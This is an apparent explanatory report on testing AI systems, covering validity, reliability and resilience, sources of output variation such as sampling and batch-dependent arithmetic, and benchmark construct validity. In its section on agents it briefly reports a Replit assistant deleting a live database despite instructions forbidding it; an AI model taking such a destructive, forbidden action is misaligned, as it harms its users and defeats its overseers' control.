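# Research on the validity, reliability and resilience of non-deterministic AI systems

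## What is being tested and what the three qualities mean

Research on the validity, reliability and resilience of non-deterministic AI systems covers how to test whether such a system will do its job and how far to trust the results. A non-deterministic system can give different outputs for the same input, as do most of the chatbots and automated assistants that companies and public offices now use. Engineers have good methods for testing payroll software or an autopilot, but those methods depend on things that a chatbot mostly lacks, such as a full written description of what it should do. The US government calls this work TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

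The practical case for testing is simple. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, warned that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, or are unpredictable in harmful ways, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. The commission's phrase "justified confidence" is apt because a bad test can lead people to deploy a poor system or reject a good one.

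### Models, agents and benchmarks

A large learned model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them until the function's outputs fit a huge body of examples well. A large language model takes in text and produces text.

Before the model can work on a sentence, software cuts the sentence into tokens. A token is a word or a common piece of a word from a fixed list, the vocabulary; *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes these pieces as frequent subword units. For the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule then takes one, the software adds it to the end, and the computation starts again on a text that is one token longer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

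P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a small example in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the choice is deterministic. Many assistants instead draw the token at random according to the probabilities, which is one of several reasons their answers vary.

Language models use a neural network to estimate word probabilities because a table of them would be too large to store. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that a table covering ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 words could need as many as 10⁵⁰ entries. There are also too many ten-word inputs for a tester to try them all.

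An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser, a customer database or a command line. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) describes an agent through its goals and its environment, and separates the actions the agent controls from the events it does not control. Those events make testing harder, since a website may change or a customer may say something odd halfway through a task. Failures can also do more damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

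NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, left agents outside the scope of its guide to good testing practice. It says many of the same practices apply to agents, but that agents raise further questions, including about the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the sandbox (the sealed-off computing environment in which a tester runs the agent). An agent's score may therefore depend partly on software other than the model.

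Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published draft guidance on benchmarks called *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but notes that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

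### What ordinary software has and a model lacks

To build a program that computes income tax, an analyst turns the formula in the law into a specification, and a programmer turns the specification into rules. A tester can work out the correct tax for one income by hand and check that the program agrees, then do the same at the edges of each tax band, where the rule changes. The same code runs for every income within a band, so a pass at one income is good evidence that the program is right for nearby incomes in that band. A lot of ordinary testing relies on this inference. It is much weaker for a learned model, which has no separate code for each band and no visible edges to check.

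Sifakis contrasts AI systems with traditional systems, which people trust because of formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), testing, fault tolerance and known operating limits. AI systems learn from data, without a complete design, and their behaviour comes from the interaction of millions of parameters.

Developers write instructions that specify how a model should behave, but an instruction to be helpful and accurate does not determine one right answer. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can inspect every one, but they are unlabelled numbers.

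NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for an international standard, describes the consequences for testers. Large models generally can't be formally verified. Engineers usually manage complexity by testing a system unit by unit, but this works badly when nobody can predict how the model's behaviour will affect the parts built on top of it. The training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Developers often don't know how their model will be used, and users don't understand how it works. Test results also become outdated as the system's environment changes. NIST concludes that evaluators will often have to work with probabilistic findings. It also acknowledges that other complex systems share some of these problems. A large bank's software is also hard to analyse completely, though its engineers can usually find the rule in the code that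 produced a wrong payment.

The same outline defines the terms behind TEVV. Evaluation is the broadest term and means determining how far something meets documented criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring a characteristic. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. The supplier verifies that a system meets the client's specification, and the client validates that it meets the need. A system can pass verification but fail validation if the specification omits something important. The specification for a language model is usually sparse, so verification covers less and more has to be checked in validation.

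This vocabulary is not final. In August 2026 NIST was still inviting comments on how to define all four terms. The request appears in the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST's method for building assessments to fit an organisation's own goals.

### Two professions, two meanings

The usual American starting point for defining these qualities is NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. Its definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use (ISO 9000:2015). Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions (ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022). NIST treats "valid and reliable"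 as a necessary condition for trust and as the basis for every other characteristic of trustworthy AI, including safety and fairness.

Psychologists define validity and reliability differently. They measure qualities such as anxiety or mathematical ability, which nobody can observe directly and which they call constructs. Their reference work in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations in education, psychology and measurement (AERA, APA and NCME) have published together since 1966. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, so no test is valid in itself. For example, a mathematics test may be good evidence for placing a pupil in a course but poor evidence for judging her teacher. Reliability means that scores stay consistent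 when someone repeats the measurement, perhaps on another day or with another marker.

An engineer who calls a chatbot reliable means that it works, whereas a psychologist who calls a test of a chatbot reliable means that repeating the test would give about the same score, even if that score is very poor.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, links the psychologists' terms validity and reliability to two kinds of error. Systematic error damages validity by shifting scores the same way every time, while random error damages reliability by scattering them. If the answer key contains mistakes, repeated runs may agree with each other and all be wrong. Psychologists therefore treat high reliability as necessary but not sufficient for high validity, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this rule to tests of AI.

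Both traditions appear in NIST's publications. The July 2025 outline lists validity and reliability as properties of a testing approach. Four months later, in a report on a pilot programme that tested AI applications with human users, NIST (2025) defined validity as the degree to which an application's output met the requirements of its intended use, which makes it a property of the application. Either usage is defensible, but a reader of the sentence "the system is valid and reliable" has to find out which one the writer meant.

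From here on, validity means the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a test result. This report uses validation for the engineers' sense. Reliability has two senses, depending on whether it describes a system or a measurement. A reliable system performs as required over a stated period and under stated conditions, while a reliable measurement gives consistent results when repeated. Rabanser and colleagues use a wider sense, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, that includes consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. This report uses robustness as a separate term but keeps their distinction between reliability and capability, because a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be very reliable within its limits.

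### Resilience and its neighbours

Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going under adverse conditions and recover afterwards. NIST's definition, adapted from the same ISO vocabulary, includes the ability to "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". Robustness is the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change.

Robustness and resilience differ in whether performance may drop. A translation service that handles regional and standard spelling equally well is robust. If its main server fails and the service switches to a simpler model, tells its users and returns to normal ten minutes later, it is resilient, even though its performance fell in the meantime.

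NIST treats security as including resilience, along with measures to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks. Security covers both the confidentiality of data and the availability of the service. A system could recover from every power cut and still be insecure because carefully worded requests could make it reveal users' records.

These qualities overlap. Rabanser and colleagues classify an agent's handling of tool failures as robustness, although most people would also call retrying a failed tool or switching to another one resilience. Still, the two can differ in practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on the same research, which covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. It reports that agents often handled real infrastructure failures well, such as a tool that stopped responding, but could fail after trivial changes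 in the wording of a request.

### Varying, sensitive and unexplained behaviour

People call AI systems "unpredictable" for at least three reasons, and each reason calls for a different test.

A non-deterministic system can produce different outputs from the same input. The Princeton researchers contrast two agents that each complete 70 out of 100 tasks. One fails the same 30 tasks every time, so its owner can list them and give them to a person. The other fails a different 30 on each run, so its owner can't know in advance which tasks to hand over. Repeated runs are needed to tell the agents apart because, as the researchers point out, both get the same standard accuracy score.

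Sensitivity to small input changes is different from randomness in outputs. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". This can happen even in a system that always gives the same output for the same input, and running the first request a thousand times would not reveal it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, separate the randomness in a model's outputs from what they call user entropy, the variety in how people phrase questions and use the answers. The two compound each other in real use, and removing all the randomness from a model would not reduce user entropy.

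Lack of explanation is a separate problem from non-determinism. A model that sorts letters to a public office into "urgent" and "routine" is fully deterministic if it always takes the most probable token and runs on a machine that repeats its arithmetic exactly, so the same letter gets the same label every time. But an analyst who traces every multiplication may still not learn what in the letter produced the label "routine", and may be able to predict the label for the next letter only by running the model on it. Running the model again on the same letter does not help, because the output never varies. By contrast, a ten-line program that simulates the roll of a die is easy to explain, even though its output varies from run to run.

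NIST uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms inside a system and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in context. But researchers who examine a model's internal computation usually call their field interpretability, and this report uses the word in that sense from here on.

### One assistant with two qualities out of three

Suppose a benefits office builds an AI assistant to answer questions about claims. Before launch, the office wants test evidence that at least nine in ten answers are correct.

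In one version, staff write the requirement and the test from the office's own leaflet. The assistant answers the leaflet questions correctly in every run, week after week. When the database of payment rates goes down, it tells claimants that it cannot quote amounts, and it resumes when the database returns. The assistant is reliable by the written requirement, and it is resilient. But claimants ask about situations such as a job that ended mid-month or a grown-up son who has moved back home. The test included no such questions, so the conclusion that claimants will get correct answers lacks validity. The assistant might answer these questions correctly, but the office does not know whether it will.

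In a second example, the office uses a different test and a different assistant. It draws a large sample of real questions, experienced caseworkers mark the answers, and the testers run every question many times. The assistant is right in seven runs out of ten. The office concludes only that, so the evidence supports its conclusion. The assistant also copes well with outages, but it is unreliable, because a claimant who asks whether savings count may hear yes on Monday and no on Tuesday. This is consistent with the psychologists' rule that validity needs reliability, because the rule concerns the measurement. The measurement here is reliable even though the assistant is not, since repeating the whole exercise would again give a figure near seven in ten.

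In the last version, the test is just as careful, the answers are correct and consistent, and the office claims only that the assistant works under normal conditions. Then the rates database fails one morning, and the assistant invents plausible amounts without giving any warning. When the database comes back, open conversations keep the invented amounts until someone restarts the service. By then, some claimants have planned their month around the wrong figure. The test conclusion is still valid, and the assistant is still reliable under the conditions the office stated, which included a working database, but it has no resilience.

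## Finding where the variation comes from

The second benefits assistant described above could tell a claimant on Monday that savings count and on Tuesday that they don't. The software may have picked a different word at random, or the arithmetic may have come out slightly differently. The company that supplies the model may have changed it overnight, or a database the assistant consults may have returned something new. It makes sense to check these causes in that order, because the first check requires changing only one setting, while the last may mean rebuilding the assistant's working environment.

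### Random sampling

For each token in its vocabulary, a model computes a raw score called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the high scores. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the probability of token i, with logit zᵢ, at temperature T:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

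Suppose only three tokens have a real chance of starting the answer about savings, and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles every logit, so the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each exponential by the total for its temperature gives the probabilities.

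| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| No | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| Usually | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

About one claimant in four is told "No" at the higher temperature, and fewer than one in eight at the lower. At temperature 0.1, the odds of "Yes" against "No" are about 22,000 to 1. The formula is undefined at temperature zero because it would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding, the deterministic choice described earlier, so the same question should always get the same answer.

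A tester should first confirm that the temperature setting has an effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models sat a graduate economics exam, found that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting. OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers, still accepts it for those models without warning. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the setting has no effect on its reasoning model. Leaving the temperature unset is also risky because defaults differ between providers and can change over time, as *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) points out.

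A tester who wants to keep the randomness that users get can instead fix the seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so the random draws repeat. The answer also repeats, but only if the probabilities are the same each time.

### Arithmetic at temperature zero

Outputs often still differ at temperature zero, and the reason lies in how computers add. They store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the rest. This rounding can happen at every addition, so the order of the additions matters:

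(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. Both lines come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

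This explains why two runs could differ, but not what changes the order. Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation, which is that the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models do thousands of calculations at once, and these may finish in an unpredictable order. The lab quotes this explanation from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got an identical result every time. It argues that computing a language model's output normally involves no step whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

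The lab's own explanation is server load. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can add up one request's long sum from start to finish. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. Four numbers that one core would add as ((a + b) + c) + d are instead added as (a + b) + (c + d), which changes the rounding. The server would give the same outputs if it received the same set of requests again, but a user controls only one of those requests, and the number of other people online at that moment affects how the server adds up the user's numbers.

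Most of these differences don't change which token is chosen, because the leading token is far ahead, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware set-up, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% on another.

Once one token changes, the model computes every later token from different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (*LLM-42*, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then ran them again on a server under ordinary load. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

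Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in its main experiment. The lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The lab then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these versions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

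### How far the arithmetic moves a score

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They also varied the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part, FP16 keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. The length of its answers to the same question typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

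The 9-point figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its BF16 answers diverged somewhere in their wording.

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of server load. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen model at temperature zero, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, a difference of about four problems, so most of the changed answers must have offset each other in the score or replaced one wrong answer with another. For a larger Llama model, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. Someone comparing overall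 scores could ignore variation of this size, but it would matter to a claimant whose answer changed.

Two servers that each give repeatable output can also differ from each other because they use different number formats. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16. Within each format, repeated runs matched exactly. Between formats, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the task. For one small Qwen model, 19% of answers to school mathematics problems were right in one format and wrong in the other. On a programming test, the same model's code either worked in both formats or failed in both for 97.6% of tasks, although the text matched on only 26.2%. An auditor who tries to reproduce a logged answer on a second server therefore needs to know which format the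 first one used.

### Changes by the provider

If an assistant gives one answer all day Monday and another all day Tuesday, server load is a less likely cause, because load rises and falls within a day. The model may have changed. Organisations usually send requests to a hosted model through a fixed address called an endpoint. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update a model's parameters, safety policies and serving equipment without changing that address. With ordinary software, by contrast, a customer can usually choose a numbered version and test it before switching.

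Some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone identified the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason for outside monitoring.

Chauvin and colleagues, whose 2025 paper gives the softmax formula, monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so they compared averages over successive groups of 24 requests and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose parameters anyone can download, which customers might expect to be the most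 stable.

No provider confirmed any of the changes the researchers asked about. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from a new chip. Still, the jumps were at least 12 standard deviations above each endpoint's recent average, so ordinary noise is unlikely to explain them.

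Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned these probabilities. The 2026 method needs only the reply. The tester looks for short prompts to which the model, at temperature zero, sometimes replies with one first token and sometimes with another, because the two are almost equally likely. Even a slight change to the model tends to break this near-tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight with lasting changes. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about 52 cents a year on average. But the researchers found suitable prompts on only about three-quarters of the endpoints they searched.

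### The environment of an agent

An agent can vary even if its model does not, because its tools and surroundings change. A benefits agent may find a new payment rate in the database, or get an error from a service that worked an hour earlier. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends basing testing and debugging on the trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and their results. Agents that fix problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps, and the effect of an early misunderstanding may appear only at the end.

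A tester can compare two trajectories for the same task and look for the first point where they differ. If the agent sent the same request to the database both times and got different replies, the difference came from the environment. If everything up to that point was identical and the agent then did something different, the cause is sampling, arithmetic or a change to the model. Later differences are much less informative because the agent is by then working from a different history in each run.

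The tester can also keep the environment constant by restoring the same copy of the database before each run, or by recording every tool's replies and playing them back. If the agent makes a request during replay that it did not make in the original run, the log will have no reply to play back. Huo and colleagues note that a long task can produce a log of more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, and that current testing frameworks offer little support for replay. Commercial products record trajectories, but developers seldom turn what they see in them into automatic tests.

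### Removing the variation or measuring it

Anyone who runs a model on their own servers can now remove most of the variation in the model itself, and the resulting slowdown has shrunk quickly. Thinking Machines Lab's first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on this work within weeks. Gond and colleagues then found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The mode also slows every request in a batch. When one request out of 11 required a repeatable answer, the speed for the whole batch fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

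Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens at full speed and then recomputes them in fixed-size groups, so that the order of addition in the check never changes. If a token does not match, the system goes back and continues from that point. Only requests that need repeatability go through the check. In the same test, LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches with filler so that they always have the same shape.

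*Detent* is the most recent of these systems. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in a fixed order, and that outputs vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. They fix only the few values that control the switching. With these values fixed, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into existing serving programs. The system needs tuning for the expected traffic. In one test, settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic made it about four times slower than settings tuned for the right kind. Its outputs match only within one installation and one group of settings.

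Fixing the seed adds almost no overhead, but whether it makes answers repeatable depends on the rest of the system. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers from SGLang's deterministic mode still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling rule. Yuan and colleagues report that using more precise arithmetic, FP32 instead of BF16, doubles both memory use and running time. They propose storing the model in BF16 and calculating in FP32, which needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and left fewer than 3.4% of answers diverging.

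A customer of a hosted model can use almost none of this. They may be able to set a temperature and a seed, but the provider controls the batches, the chips and the number format. The realistic choice for most organisations is therefore to measure the variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend this even to researchers with their own hardware. If resources allow, they advise sampling at a temperature above zero, running the test several times, and reporting the average with error bars. Otherwise, they suggest a single greedy run in FP32. A later section covers how many runs a test needs.

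Exact repetition is most useful for finding faults. A developer who can reproduce a bad answer can change one thing at a time until it goes away, and an auditor can check that a logged answer came from the stated model. Gond and colleagues say evaluation also needs exact repetition, but this is less convincing when the evaluation is meant to predict what users will experience.

### Why a frozen version can mislead

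In the savings example, the assistant always answers "Yes" when tested at temperature zero. If "Yes" is correct, it gets full marks on the question, although a third of claimants would not get that answer at temperature 1. If "No" is correct, it gets zero, although about a quarter of claimants would get the right answer at temperature 1. These errors may partly cancel out over many questions, but the results at temperature zero can't show by how much.

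Setting the temperature to zero can raise or lower the overall error. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature zero gave the best accuracy in 60% of them, and a higher temperature did in the other 40%. The differences were often modest, and with the longest documents most were below 2 percentage points. A test at temperature zero may therefore give roughly the right average, but it doesn't measure how often one person would get two different answers to the same question.

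Removing only the batch effects causes a smaller version of the same problem. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 answers took the less common branch. Both branches were true, since Queens is part of New York City. If the less common one had been a harmful mistake, a batch-invariant test would have shown it either every time or never, and neither result would have revealed the actual rate. The branch a deterministic system takes is also partly an accident of its settings. Xin and colleagues found that their system could give different text for the same problem under two groups of settings, each perfectly repeatable.

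The objection no longer applies if the organisation deploys the frozen version itself, because claimants then get exactly what the testers got, at least until someone changes the model or a claimant words the question differently. An office that buys a hosted assistant running at temperature 1 can't deploy a frozen version. It should test at temperature 1, on several days and at both busy and quiet hours, and record the model's name, the settings and the time of every run.

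## Checking that a test measures what it claims to measure

A tester can record every setting, repeat every run and still measure the wrong thing, as the benefits office did with its leaflet questions. Before running the test, the tester should write down what people will conclude from the score, and then look for reasons to doubt that conclusion.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts a four-step procedure from educational testing: state the conclusion, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Someone who also has to build the test starts from a decision, defines a construct, chooses tasks that represent it and fixes the scoring before they can look for evidence against the intended interpretation of the score.

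### From "good at medical advice" to a testable claim

Suppose a health service is considering a chatbot for its website to help people decide whether they need a doctor. The vendor says the chatbot is "good at medical advice" and points to its score on medical licensing questions. This kind of evidence is common. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested them on public benchmarks built from medical exams. But the health service needs to know whether the public will make better choices with the chatbot than without it, and the exam score matters only if it helps predict those choices.

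The next step is to define the construct. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a background concept, everything people might mean by a term, from a systematized concept, one explicit definition tied to things an observer can see. "Good at medical advice" could mean correct diagnosis, clear language, reassurance or knowing when to refer someone. The health service might decide that the chatbot is good at medical advice if adults without medical training who use it about a new health problem choose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, more often than similar adults who use whatever they normally would.

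That definition openly leaves out long-term illness and emotional support, so a nurse or a patients' group can object before anyone writes the test questions. Wallach and colleagues see this as a main benefit of separating the definition from the measuring instrument, since few people outside the field can critique scoring code.

The tester then chooses tasks and checks their content validity, meaning how well they cover the construct. Alaa and colleagues illustrate this with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. A 1982 review found that it covered six of the nine official criteria for depression well, covered two partly, and left out agitation. The health service could make the same check by comparing its test scenarios with a record of the problems people contact it about.

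Benchmarks can leave large gaps in coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the capabilities listed in the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, and reliable performance for 31.2%. No question covered evading human oversight or self-replication.

Scoring needs the same care, because a scoring rule can reward bad answers. Models tested on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, made five guesses per photograph, and the answer counted as right if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. Five sensible labels for a picture of a dog in a street could get no marks. A plain percentage of correct answers would also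 count all mistakes equally, although for the health service, sending someone with a cold to hospital is a much smaller mistake than telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to rest.

The last step is to look for evidence against the claim. An important check is criterion validity, which is how well a score predicts or correlates with an outside outcome that matters. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly the test the health service needs. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed unanimously on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any method they would normally use at home.

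Given the full scenario, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts help explain this. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often did not include it in their final answer. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other lying down in a dark room.

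The researchers also gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. MedQA therefore had little criterion validity for this decision. All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but showing that would require another trial with real users.

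Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what a tester has to show for increasingly ambitious conclusions. Applied to a medical benchmark, their conditions look like this:

| Conclusion from a good score | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model would do as well on new questions of the same kind | Its training did not include the test questions, which are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them |
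| It would do well on other medical benchmarks | Its performance holds up on related tasks and data, and other scoring methods give compatible results |
| It is good at diagnosis | The questions capture what diagnosis involves and cover its range, and the scoring reflects doing it well |
| The health service should use it | The rule for deciding reflects benefits and harms, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

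The vendor went straight from the top row to the bottom row. A health service that fills in the rows between will also have most of the material for an assurance case, the structured argument for deployment that a later section describes.

### How benchmarks do in practice

Few benchmark designers do all of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, then recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

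Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience was the only basis for choosing items in 12.3% of cases and part of the basis in another 27.0%. Choosing items for convenience can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exam questions written for pupils without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so they are poor evidence of how a model handles large numbers. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

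These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also missed benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. But only about one paper in six used any statistics to compare models, and many papers would have to be miscoded to change the conclusion that few do.

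Wallach and colleagues argue that ideas such as "reasoning" or "stereotyping" are abstract and disputed, much like "democracy" or "ideology", which social scientists have spent more than fifty years learning to measure. They say AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to a benchmark without first defining what they want to measure. For example, MATH and FrontierMath are both well-known benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, but MATH is about problem-solving ability and FrontierMath is about AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without either score being wrong.

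Wallach and colleagues respond to peers who object that current tests "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. They say this is no longer good enough when organisations are using AI systems in more and more settings. They accept that changing the field's habits will take a lot of work. They also say that nobody knows definitively how much evidence makes a measurement valid enough, except that the standard should be higher when more is at stake. Their framework therefore helps people see what they disagree about, but a health service can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

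### Comparing benchmarks with each other

The health service can compare scores with an outcome, but someone measuring reasoning often has no outcome to use. They have to rely on construct validity in its original, narrower sense, which means that differences in the construct cause the differences in scores. Tests of the same construct should rank models in much the same order, which psychologists call convergent validity, and should agree less with tests of other constructs, which they call discriminant validity.

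Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as they agreed with each other, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities. Benchmarks of safety concepts such as bias and refusal often agreed weakly with others of the same kind, and some pairs did not agree at all. In a subset of benchmarks covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

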